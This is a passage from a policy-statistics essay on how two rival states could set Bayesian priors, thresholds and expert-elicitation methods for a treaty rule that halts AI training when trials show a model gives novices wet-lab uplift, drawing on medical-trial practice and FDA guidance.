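At each look the parties also have to decide whether to wait for more data. They can use the predictive probability, which is the chance, given the results so far, that the final analysis will meet the halt criterion. To find it, statisticians work out which possible sets of remaining results would lead to a halt and add up their current probabilities. If Green had seen three successes in the first 20 volunteers, it would put the probability of danger at 42%, just short of a halt, and the chance of a halt by the end would be 32%. After no successes in 20, that chance would be below 1%, and Green could reasonably stop the trial without testing the remaining volunteers.

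If the 2025 trial were repeated at the same size with the same models, a flat prior and a 10% threshold would give the repeat about a 19% chance of changing the verdict to a halt. To do so, it would have to find a risk ratio above roughly 1.7. With a 50% threshold the chance is under 2%, so a state that accepted that threshold would have little reason to pay for the repeat.

### The FDA's three ways to set the numbers

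The FDA's draft guidance describes three ways of choosing a and c, and each would suit a different kind of halt agreement.

One way to choose the threshold c is to target a false-positive rate, typically 2.5% in drug trials. Statisticians simulate many trials of a drug that doesn't work and raise c until the share that succeed falls to that rate. Blue and Green could do this without agreeing on a prior. To keep false alarms below 5% in the original example, Blue could set its threshold at 30% and Green at 70%, and both would halt at eight successes or more. These different thresholds cancel the difference between their priors and produce the conventional rule, but c then no longer reflects how much danger anyone is willing to accept. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) cites the statistician Frank Harrell's objection that combining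 Bayesian probabilities with false-positive targets causes confusion, because decision makers need the probability that the effect is real.

Another way is to treat the posterior as the actual probability that the drug works. If it is 98%, the regulator decides whether a 2% chance of approving a useless drug is acceptable. The FDA allows this when the prior accurately sums up what was known before the trial. Blue and Green disagree about whether the prior does that.

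The remaining approach is to weigh the consequences, as in the formula with F and M. The FDA would let sponsors choose the criterion with the lowest expected loss, taking into account the seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments. In principle, this approach fits a halt agreement best because each state must say what it fears, but it also gives the states more to argue about.

Whichever approach a sponsor takes, the FDA wants a criterion for every planned analysis and simulations of how the rule would perform under a range of assumptions. It notes that the prior usually matters more in small trials and early analyses. An early halt would therefore depend most on the prior, which the parties would find hardest to agree on.

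### Lifting a halt

If the same threshold applied in both directions, a model with a posterior of 11% would be halted and one at 9% released, and results from a few more volunteers could move a model from one side to the other. Zhou and Ji explain that if the posterior is 94% today, its expected value after the next observation is still 94%, so it doesn't drift reliably in either direction. Training could stop and start repeatedly while the posterior stayed near the threshold.

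Each switch requires companies to reassign staff and inspectors to check that the computers are idle. Suppose a switch in either direction is half as bad as a needless halt, and a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless halt. When the earlier comparison includes the burden of switching, the parties halt if the probability of danger is above 15% and restart if it is below 5%. Between those thresholds, they leave things as they are.

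Trial designers already use gaps like this. Massonnaud and colleagues simulated trials that end with a positive verdict above an upper threshold, end with a negative verdict below a lower one, and otherwise continue. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 on long virology tasks had a similar gap, with scores between 50% and 80% calling for further evaluation. Lower scores ruled out concern, and higher scores confirmed it.

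A lower restart threshold requires more evidence. With a flat prior and success rates like those of 2025, a trial that found no uplift would need about 320 volunteers to bring the probability of a doubling under 5%, roughly twice as many as took part. Checking the results often would again be a problem, this time because each check adds another chance of clearing a dangerous model by luck.

Researchers could collect data that might lift a halt by testing the same model with new volunteers, but a developer might prefer to change the model or add safeguards. The changed model would need its own trial, and the parties would have to decide how much the old results still counted. They would also have to decide what happens if no new evidence arrives. If the halt continues until a trial clears the model, the state that wants to resume has a reason to pay for one. That state can wait if the halt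 expires after a year, and its rival would have to run a trial to seek an extension.

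## How much can a skeptical or an enthusiastic prior change the verdict?

With a flat prior, the 2025 laboratory trial left a 6% probability that AI at least doubles novices' success. But Blue doubts that an AI model can help novices much, and Green expects that it can, so neither has a flat prior. Medical statisticians have a standard way to turn both attitudes into priors.

### Two priors from one number

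*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) bases both priors on the effect that a trial's designers hope to detect. The skeptical prior is a normal distribution centered on no effect, with a spread that leaves a 5% chance that the true effect exceeds this target. The enthusiastic prior has the same spread but is centered on the target, which leaves a 5% chance of no effect or a negative one. An enthusiast in medicine hopes the treatment works, but Green would hold the enthusiastic prior because it fears that AI helps.

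Spiegelhalter and colleagues credit the statistician Jerome Cornfield with introducing the skeptical prior in 1966. Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, imagined a "cautious reasonable skeptic" whose beliefs need not be those of any real person. They considered it ethical to randomize patients as long as this skeptic would not prefer either treatment. They then tried 84 priors on the early results of a trial in newborns, in which all nine babies on an artificial lung and six of the ten on the usual treatment survived. Using one skeptical and one enthusiastic prior is much simpler, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that the two can reasonably bound the range of opinion.

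The recipe appeals to Blue and Green because it requires only a target effect, and they have already agreed on a danger level of 2. Neither has to reveal its intelligence or prove that it is sincere.

On the log scale, Blue's prior is centered on 0 (a risk ratio of 1) and Green's on the danger level, 0.69 (a risk ratio of 2). Each prior is a normal distribution with 5% of its probability beyond the other's center. That puts the centers 1.645 standard deviations apart, so both priors have a standard deviation of 0.69 / 1.645, or 0.42.

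On the same scale, the estimate from Hong and colleagues is −0.24, with a standard error of 0.61. The precision is 5.6 for each prior and 2.7 for the trial, so the posterior has a precision of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The means are:

Blue: (5.6 × 0 + 2.7 × −0.24) / 8.3 = −0.08, a risk ratio of 0.93

Green: (5.6 × 0.69 + 2.7 × −0.24) / 8.3 = 0.39, a risk ratio of 1.48

The probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 1% for Blue and 19% for Green. With a threshold of 10%, Green halts training and Blue continues.

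They would disagree at any threshold between about 1% and 19%. That range covers the thresholds of every state that considers a missed danger between about 4 and 75 times as bad as a needless halt.

The trial lowered both probabilities, Blue's from 5% and Green's from 50%, but changed neither verdict. At a 10% threshold, Green would have wanted a halt before the trial began. With the same success rates, a trial of about 250 people instead of 153 would have brought Green's probability below 10%.

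Each prior carries about twice as much weight as the trial. Blue reasons as if it had seen a trial of about 320 volunteers that found no uplift, and Green as if a trial of the same size had found a doubling. In the standard medical design, with 90% power, a skeptical prior built this way carries only about a quarter of the weight of the planned trial. The priors carry so much more weight here because so few volunteers succeeded.

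The recipe also ties the priors to the danger level, so if the parties raise that level, both priors widen and Green's center moves up.

| Danger level | Standard deviation of both priors | Blue's probability of exceeding it (skeptical) | Flat prior | Green's probability (enthusiastic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 3% | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

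At a danger level of 3, both states would continue training. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn that if the target is unrealistically large, the skeptical prior no longer expresses the intended skepticism. A state could weaken its rival's prior while appearing to negotiate only about the danger level.

### How much data would bring them together?

Suppose that a larger trial finds success rates of 5% without AI and 15% with it, a risk ratio of 3, and that the states will halt only if they are 90% sure that the true ratio exceeds 2. With n people in each group, the variance of the log risk ratio is about:

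0.85 / (0.15 × n) + 0.95 / (0.05 × n) = 24.7 / n

Green reaches 90% and is convinced with about 345 people per group, when Blue's probability is still about 65%. Blue needs about 690 people per group to reach 90%, which would take nine times as many volunteers as the trial had in 2025.

With a flat prior, the probability would reach 90% sooner than with either of the other priors, at about 250 people per group. Green's prior is centered on 2, so it pulls the estimate below an observed ratio of 3. An enthusiastic prior can therefore make a very large effect less believable, even though it makes a moderate one more believable.

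The required sample size rises quickly as the result gets closer to the danger level. If 12.5% of the AI group succeeded instead of 15%, Green would need about 985 people per group and Blue about 1,720.

The threshold matters even more. If it were 10%, Blue would halt once it saw at least that chance that the model was dangerous, even if it still thought the model was probably safe. At the original success rates, that would happen after about 32 people per group, although the normal approximation is poor with so few successes. If the states can agree that a missed danger is much worse than a needless halt, a skeptical prior will not delay a halt for long when the effect is large.

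### The EOLIA trial, prior by prior

Doctors have had a similar argument over the EOLIA trial, which tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in 249 adults with severe lung failure. ECMO is the artificial lung from the newborn trial, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. After 60 days, 35% of those who received ECMO early had died, compared with 46% of those who received conventional ventilation.

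The risk ratio for death was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.04, so the result fell just short of statistical significance. According to *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the trial stopped at 75% of its planned recruitment under a rule for ending it when success looked unlikely, and 28% of the conventional group had switched to ECMO as a rescue treatment. One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was no better than keeping it for rescue, while another said that ECMO "probably has some benefit".

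Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, reanalyzed the EOLIA trial with a range of priors. A risk ratio below 1 means that ECMO saves lives, and the trial's designers had hoped to detect a ratio of 0.67. The prior labeled "skeptical" in the table leaves a 5% chance of an effect at least that large. The "strongly enthusiastic" prior is centered on 0.67 and leaves a 5% chance of harm. The other two reference priors use a smaller target effect, a ratio of 0.78, from a classic trial of gentler ventilation.

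| Prior | Imaginary earlier trial | Estimated risk ratio (95% interval) | Probability of any benefit | Probability of a ratio below 0.8 | Below 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost flat | None | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 60% | 18% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, ratio 0.67 | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) | 99% | 73% | 22% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, ratio 0.78 | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 61% | 8% |
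| Skeptical | 100 patients, ratio 1 | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.07) | 93% | 39% | 5% |
| Strongly skeptical | 264 patients, ratio 1 | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| Earlier studies at full weight | Real data | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 83% | 48% |
| Earlier studies with 75% less weight | Real data | 0.74 (0.56 to 0.98) | 98% | 72% | 36% |

ECMO probably has some benefit under every prior, but a rule that required 95% certainty would still split the verdict, because neither skeptical prior reaches that threshold. The probability that ECMO cuts deaths by at least a fifth varies much more, from 18% to 83%. That effect is close to what the trial observed, so modest shifts in the estimate change the probability a lot. A halt agreement would have the same difficulty whenever a model's measured uplift was near the danger level.

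*Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, a health technology assessment, objects that the reanalysis was unplanned and that most of its priors were too flexible. Goligher and colleagues acknowledge the lack of planning, but reply that they kept the original hypothesis and outcome, and that it was too late to ask doctors for their prior beliefs once the results were public. Showing the whole range of priors makes it harder to hide a convenient choice, but it doesn't settle which row a doctor should use. Goligher and colleagues leave that choice to the reader, whereas Blue and Green could not each choose their own row and still have a common rule.

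Goligher and colleagues also judge whether a prior is reasonable by comparing its strength with the size of real trials. They regard the strongly skeptical prior as the limit of reasonable doubt, because no trial of modern ECMO had enrolled as many as 264 patients. Blue's prior in the uplift example looks too strong by this standard, since it is worth 320 imaginary volunteers, twice as many as in the largest real trial. Blue could reply that its doubts come from other evidence, such as failed weapons programs, but it would have to show some of that evidence. The same criticism applies to Green's prior, which is just as strong.

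### Which prior is the cautious one?

In drug approval, a skeptical prior is the cautious choice because it makes a lucky result less likely to put a useless drug on the market, and patients keep their existing treatment in the meantime. In a halt rule, a skeptical prior lets training continue unless the evidence of danger is strong.

In a trial as imprecise as the one in 2025, with a threshold of 10%, Blue would halt if the observed risk ratio was above about 2.2, while Green would halt unless it was below about 0.5. AI would have to appear to cut novices' success in half before Green would let training continue.

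| Prior | Harmless models halted (true ratio 1) | Dangerous models missed (true ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical (Blue) | 10% | 55% |
| Enthusiastic (Green) | 87% | 1% |

Blue's prior protects against needless halts, and Green's protects against missed dangers. Which prior is more cautious depends on which error is worse. Neither prior looks attractive in a trial this small, because Blue misses more than half of the dangerous models and Green halts nearly everything.

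Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggested in a paper that drug regulators use skeptical priors. When they presented it to the Royal Statistical Society, Peter Armitage, a leading medical statistician, objected that regulators should take signs of toxicity at face value and not play them down because other drugs had not shown them. Uplift is closer to a toxic effect than to a cure, so his objection applies to Blue.

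In their reply, Spiegelhalter and colleagues defended some skepticism even about a finding of harm, if it was surprising. But they would still stop a trial more readily for harm than for benefit, because they would accept a new treatment only if it showed a worthwhile advantage. They would thus express their caution in the decision rule and use the prior only for what they believed.

Blue and Green would do well to copy this separation, with each state defending its prior as a belief about what AI does. If Green chose both an enthusiastic prior and a 10% threshold because a missed danger would be terrible, it would count the same fear twice. Blue could make the same mistake in the other direction by letting its dislike of halts shape both numbers.

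Skeptical priors in medicine also rest on a track record. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend them because most new treatments turn out not to work, and say they could be unattractive in a field where most new treatments do. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance gives similar reasons for a skeptical prior, such as repeated failures in trials of closely related drugs, or a new drug that can offer only a small improvement on an existing one. It adds that such priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

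Uplift trials have no comparable record. Blue could cite the laboratory trial, and Green could cite the fourfold uplift measured at the computer. Blue might also argue that a new model is only a small improvement on one that has already passed. That would be fair for a single release, but over several releases small improvements could add up to a dangerous one.

### Convincing the side that doubts the result

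The two priors are most useful as a check on stopping a trial early. The FDA suggests a skeptical prior when a trial might stop early for success, because the skepticism offsets lucky early results. It suggests an enthusiastic prior when a trial might stop for futility, because the drug seems not to work. Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated that if researchers analyze a trial five times, a skeptical prior with as much weight as 27% of the planned sample keeps false positives at 5%. Researchers can use such a prior instead of raising the probability threshold for repeated looks.

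As a general principle, the data should convince whoever is least inclined to believe them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues say the prior stands for "an adversary who will need to be disillusioned by the data". *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* extends this principle to finished trials, which should have enough data to persuade both pessimists and optimists.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues reanalyzed two cancer trials, one of which tested misonidazole, a drug meant to strengthen radiotherapy. The drug turned out to damage patients' nerves. By the third interim analysis, even someone who started with an enthusiastic prior would have put the chance that the benefit justified this damage at only 1.6%, so the researchers had good reason to stop the trial.

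The other trial tested a combination of two drugs for bowel cancer. On the data alone, the probability that it was worth its side effects was 78%, but a skeptic would have put it at 35%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that the trial might have continued. They note that European doctors had not adopted the treatment and were still running their own trials.

In a halt agreement, the principle would require Blue's consent to halt a model and Green's consent to clear it. In a trial as imprecise as the one in 2025, with a 10% threshold, Blue and Green would disagree whenever the observed risk ratio fell between about 0.5 and 2.2. They would disagree in 76% of trials of a harmless model and 54% of trials of a model that doubles success. With 690 people per group, the range would shrink to roughly 1.5 to 1.8.

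Undecided doctors can keep enrolling patients, since a trial is the accepted way to treat people when nobody knows which treatment is better. Blue and Green would have to decide whether to continue training in the meantime. If they continue until Blue is convinced of the danger, they are using Blue's rule, and if they stop until Green is convinced the model is safe, they are using Green's. The principle can settle the dispute when there are plenty of data, but with a small trial Blue and Green end up arguing about what happens by default instead of about their priors.

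It also fails if one side cannot be convinced. In the discussion of the 1994 paper, G. B. Newman introduced the "Bayesian bigot", who rejects a treatment whatever the trial finds. A state could make itself harder to convince without announcing it. If Blue gave a doubling a prior chance of one in a thousand instead of 5%, the trial with success rates of 5% and 15% would need about 1,550 people per group to convince Blue, instead of 690. Writing the 5% figure into the treaty would prevent this.

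Another statistician in the discussion, Jay Herson, doubted that drug companies would accept a set of priors, because they would fear that regulators would pick the one least favorable to their drug. States would have the same fear. Rosemary Bailey asked whether using the two priors differed from a conventional test of two null hypotheses. Under such a test, Blue and Green would halt training only if the data ruled out zero uplift, and clear a model only if the data ruled out a doubling. They would not need priors, but they would still need a default, because the 2025 trial ruled out neither.

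Bradley Carlin proposed working backward from the decision to the priors that would justify it. For the 2025 trial, with a 10% threshold and the same spread as before, any prior centered on a risk ratio above about 1.6 leads to a halt. Blue and Green would then only have to agree on whether the best guess before the trial should be above or below 1.6, rather than on an exact prior, and they could ask experts.

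## Can experts supply the prior?

Blue and Green need only a best guess from each expert to use Carlin's cutoff of 1.6. A full prior also needs a spread, which shows how far off the expert thinks that guess could be. Statisticians use the term "elicitation" for getting both from a person.

### From a hunch to a distribution

Suppose an interviewer asks a virologist about the risk ratio for a new model. The virologist starts with the lowest and highest values she finds plausible, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Her median is 1.5, so she thinks the true ratio is equally likely to be above or below that. She sees a 25% chance that it is below 1.1 and a 25% chance that it is above 2.

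A computer then finds the curve closest to these answers. On the log scale, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.44 fits them well. The interviewer tells her what else this curve implies, such as a 5% chance that the ratio is above 3.1 and a 5% chance that it is below 0.72. If either seems wrong, she changes her answers and the computer fits a new curve. Combining her final curve with the 2025 laboratory trial would lower her probability of a doubling from 25% to about 8%.

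*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) recommends asking about frequencies where possible. The interviewer could ask how many of 100 novices would succeed without AI and how many with it. But two separate answers don't determine the ratio, since an expert who overestimates novices will probably be too high on both. It would be better to give the expert a rate without AI and ask what the rate with AI would be if that were correct.

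### Three ways to question a group

Hanea and colleagues report that a panel of 5 to 12 experts is usually enough, and that credentials don't predict how well someone judges uncertain facts. They compare three established methods, which differ mainly in how each combines the experts' answers into one prior.

In the Sheffield method, the experts declare their interests, answer privately, and then see and discuss one another's probability curves. A facilitator then helps them agree on a single curve. If they can't agree, they describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*). Blue's expert could accept such a curve without giving up her own opinion.

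The mathematician Roger Cooke's method replaces the discussion with a test. Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for seed questions whose answers the organizers know. With 20 questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest quantile, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would stray at least this far from that pattern by chance. An expert with two true values beyond each end scores about 0.62, and one with four beyond each end scores about 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and the product sets the expert's weight in the average. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 100 times the weight of the second. Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight.

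The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines discussion with averaging. Experts give a private estimate, see a summary of everyone's answers, discuss them, and then give a second private estimate. The organizers average the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a remote trial in which 76 participants forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Because the protocol can be run remotely, Blue's and Green's experts would not need to travel to each other's countries.

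### Which method does better?

Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to settle this. Williams and colleagues ran a small direct comparison in which three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions with known answers. The Sheffield method did best on two of three scores, and Cooke's method did best on the third, which measured how close the medians were to the truth. However, the specialists had already answered the questions alone before the Sheffield session, so that method benefited from a second attempt.

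Cooke's method gave one of the three specialists no weight. When Williams and colleagues left out four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, that specialist received the largest weight, 45%. Whoever chose the seed questions for Blue and Green could therefore largely determine which experts counted.

Cooke's method has a better record in larger collections of studies. In an early set of 45, it beat equal weights in 44, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) avoided reusing questions by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights still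 won in 42 of 49 studies, again on Cooke's own formula, because they produced narrower distributions. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A halt rule depends on the probability of a large uplift, so I would hesitate to trade calibration for narrowness.

Asking experts for whole distributions seems to matter more than how those distributions are weighted. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from averaging their distributions equally and taking the median of the result, and 1.65 times as large as the error from doing so with performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close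 to the correct answer of 200.

Also, if most seed questions about AI concerned its progress, one unexpected jump could push many correct answers outside an expert's ranges at once. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated such related questions and found that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

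*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) warns that seeking consensus can make a prior artificially narrow, and that performance weights can favor experts who are well informed but biased. The IDEA protocol with equal weights seems easiest for rival states to accept, because each state can see that its experts count as much as the other's and the discussion doesn't have to end in agreement. The drawback is that poor judges count as much as good ones, which is one reason to look at how experts have done on this question.

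### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the 2025 laboratory trial had results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

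| Group | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of medians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Biosecurity experts and virologists combined | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest from the result. The groups were so small that the gaps could be due to chance, but the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of Parry and colleagues' resamples of the data.

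The forecasters' clearest mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed. Even if the true success rate with AI had been the superforecasters' 16%, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time. The trial provides much weaker evidence about the ratio, because its 95% interval includes the ratios implied by every group in the table.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters, respondents expected AI to match top virologists on a test around 2030. AI did so within months. Blue and Green can't correct expert forecasts by moving them all up or all down, because the experts expected too little of AI on a test and too much of it in the laboratory.

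### Ratio or difference?

The superforecasters expected AI to double novices' success rate. The virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third, but their predicted increase was larger in percentage points.

This would change the verdict in a halt agreement. A prior centered on the superforecasters' ratio of 2 is the same as Green's, which left a 19% probability of a doubling after the 2025 trial. A prior with the same spread centered on the virologists' ratio of 1.3 would leave 5%. At a threshold of 10%, only the superforecasters' prior leads to a halt. If the states had instead defined danger as a rise of 9 percentage points, the virologists' best guess would be above that level and the superforecasters' below it.

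A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what the forecasters believed. Suppose three forecasters predict that AI will raise a success rate from 4% to 16%, from 10% to 12%, and from 20% to 22%. The median predictions are 10% without AI and 16% with it, a ratio of 1.6, but the median of the three individual ratios is 1.2. An elicitation for a halt rule should ask each person for the ratio directly.

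A mistake about the starting rate also affects the two scales differently. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. That would be a risk ratio of about 3.3 from the actual starting rate of 6.6%, but only 1.5 from the 30% that the virologists expected. The percentage-point difference is closer to the harm, because it shows how many more of every hundred people who try could succeed. But success rates in an eight-week exercise with volunteers may be far from those of real attackers, and Blue and Green might find it easier to agree that AI multiplies the chances by some factor in both settings.

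### From uplift to a danger level

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely humans were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after seeing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. Seeing the other predictions may explain part of the narrowing, since it can bring forecasts closer together without making them more accurate.

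The spread of forecasters' best guesses is a poor substitute for asking each forecaster how unsure they are. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of forecasts of the success rate in the group with AI ran from 6% to 7.5%. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would spread the middle half of results in groups of 77 from about 5% to 9%.

The most useful questions for a halt rule were hypothetical. The forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift. Their median forecast for the chance of an outbreak per year rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

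These answers lie close to a straight line, with each additional percentage point of success adding about 0.02 percentage points to the outbreak risk. Doubling the success rate from 5% to 10% would raise the risk from 0.3% to about 0.4%. Blue and Green could set a danger level by working back from the harm they won't accept. If they decided that an extra outbreak risk of one in 500 per year justified a halt, the danger level would be a success rate of 15%, or a risk ratio of 3. At that level, even Green would have let training continue after the 2025 trial.

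This line should be treated with caution for two reasons. The fivefold scenario kept the success rate without AI at 5%, so it can't show whether forecasters were reacting to the ratio or the difference. People also may not change their forecasts as much as their hypothetical answers suggest. In the institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the risk of a similar outbreak at 0.3% and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the test. AI had passed that level by the time of the later survey, yet the median was again 0.3%. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed somewhat, but a treaty that relied on the first set of answers would have based its danger level on a concern that the later panel didn't seem to share.

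### Two ways to average opinions

Suppose one expert puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 2% and another puts it at 40%. A linear pool takes the weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights:

(0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21

A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales it so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a single event, this means multiplying the odds, each raised to the power of its weight. The odds are 0.02/0.98 and 0.40/0.60, so with equal weights:

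√(0.0204 × 0.667) = 0.117, a probability of about 10%

At a threshold of 15%, the linear pool triggers a halt but the logarithmic pool does not. The formulas differ most when someone is nearly certain. Williams and colleagues point out that if any expert gives a value zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the others believe. One expert who considered danger impossible could therefore prevent every halt under the logarithmic pool, but in a linear pool of two could only halve the other expert's figure.

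The linear pool is flawed because its result depends on whether the experts pool before or after they apply new data. In the original example, seven successes among 40 volunteers multiplied the odds of danger by 2.6. The linear pool gives 41% if the two experts pool before applying these data and 34% if each applies them first. The logarithmic pool gives 23% in either order. A treaty that used linear pooling would have to fix the order in advance.

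The same formulas can combine whole distributions. Blue's skeptical prior gives a 5% chance of at least a doubling, and Green's enthusiastic prior gives a 50% chance. A linear pool of the two gives 27.5%, and a logarithmic pool gives about 21%. After the 2025 trial, the pooled estimates fall to 7% and 6%, so training would continue under either formula if the threshold were 10%. The linear pool falls further because the trial's result fits Blue's prior better than Green's, which raises Blue's share of the mixture from 50% to 68%.

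Penn (2026) presents *bayprior*, a software package for building and checking priors, and warns that pooling can hide disagreement when experts' distributions hardly overlap. The package also checks whether data conflict with a prior by calculating how often a result at least as far from the prior's center as the observed one would occur if the prior were right. For the 2025 trial, that figure is about 75% for Blue's prior and 21% for Green's. Neither is low enough to discredit a prior, so the trial gives the states no grounds for dropping one and keeping the other.

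### Could an AI model be the neutral expert?

AI models can answer elicitation questions in minutes, and Blue and Green might hope that models from different companies would give independent opinions. Zou and Liu (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* by describing datasets on subjects such as house prices and diabetes to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models gave a best guess of each feature's effect, with a standard deviation for each guess.

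The models made nearly the same mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.93 to 0.99, whether the answers came from one model or from different companies' models, and rewording the question made little difference. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. If the errors of K answers have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.95, 20 answers are worth about 1.05 independent ones.

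Some automated systems treat such answers as independent and add up their precisions, which makes the combined standard deviation of 20 equally confident answers about 4.5 times too small. Zou and Liu prove that if the answers share a bias, pooling more of them this way narrows the estimate around a wrong value. The models' stated uncertainty offers little protection, since their intervals contained the true value between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

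The best guesses improved predictions on six of 18 further datasets and worsened them on four. When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, Claude gave the same uninformative prior every time, so its useful guesses depended on prior information about the subject. For an uplift trial, a model would draw on much the same published work as the human experts. Its training data may also include the 2025 trial's results, in which case combining its prior with that trial would count the evidence twice. Blue and Green would have to watch for this double counting with human experts as well.

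Zou and Liu did not ask about biology or uplift, and both companies are American. A Chinese model might make different mistakes. But a halt would stop training at the companies that build the strongest models, so neither state would have much reason to consider their models neutral.

Seed questions could show which models are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's weights protected a group of AI models from its noisiest members. But no choice of weights can remove an error that every model shares. If Blue and Green want AI models on the panel at all, they should count the models together as one expert and set the width of that expert's distribution using the models' record on seed questions instead of their stated confidence.

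## What rules do medical regulators set for borrowed evidence?

The FDA prefers priors built from data to priors built from opinions. Its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) notes that Bayesian methods are less controversial when the prior comes from earlier trials. It also warns that if the agency's outside advisers disagree with the expert opinions behind a prior, this could delay or endanger a device's approval.

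In statistics, borrowing means using data from earlier or related studies in the analysis of a new one. Blue and Green could borrow from the 2025 laboratory trial when they test a newer model. Like device makers, they would have to decide which studies to use and how much each should count. The FDA covered these questions for devices in 2010 and for drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, in its January 2026 draft. Neither document is legally binding, but applicants have good reason to follow them because the FDA decides whether they can sell their products.

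### Agreeing on the prior before the trial

Under the FDA's 2010 guidance, a company chooses its prior information and its statistical model at the design stage. Different choices can lead to different decisions, so the FDA wants to agree on both with the company before the trial begins, usually over several meetings. A later change "may imperil the scientific validity of the trial results". The agency also advises against switching between a conventional and a Bayesian analysis during a trial. It asks for the data and the computer code so its own statisticians can check the results.

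Devices were a natural place to start because most act physically on one part of the body and new versions often differ only slightly from old ones, so earlier results are likely to carry over. A company can draw on overseas trials, patient registries, pilot studies and data on very similar products. The FDA recommends that these studies resemble the new trial in their methods and date from roughly the same period. The company should include unfavorable studies as well as favorable ones, and explain why it included or left out each one.

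An advisory panel may question a prior even after the FDA has accepted it. The FDA therefore tells companies to be ready to defend the prior on clinical and statistical grounds, and to show how the results would change under other priors. Blue and Green would face a similar problem if a new government or a skeptical legislature rejected a prior that its country's negotiators had signed.

### How strong can a prior be?

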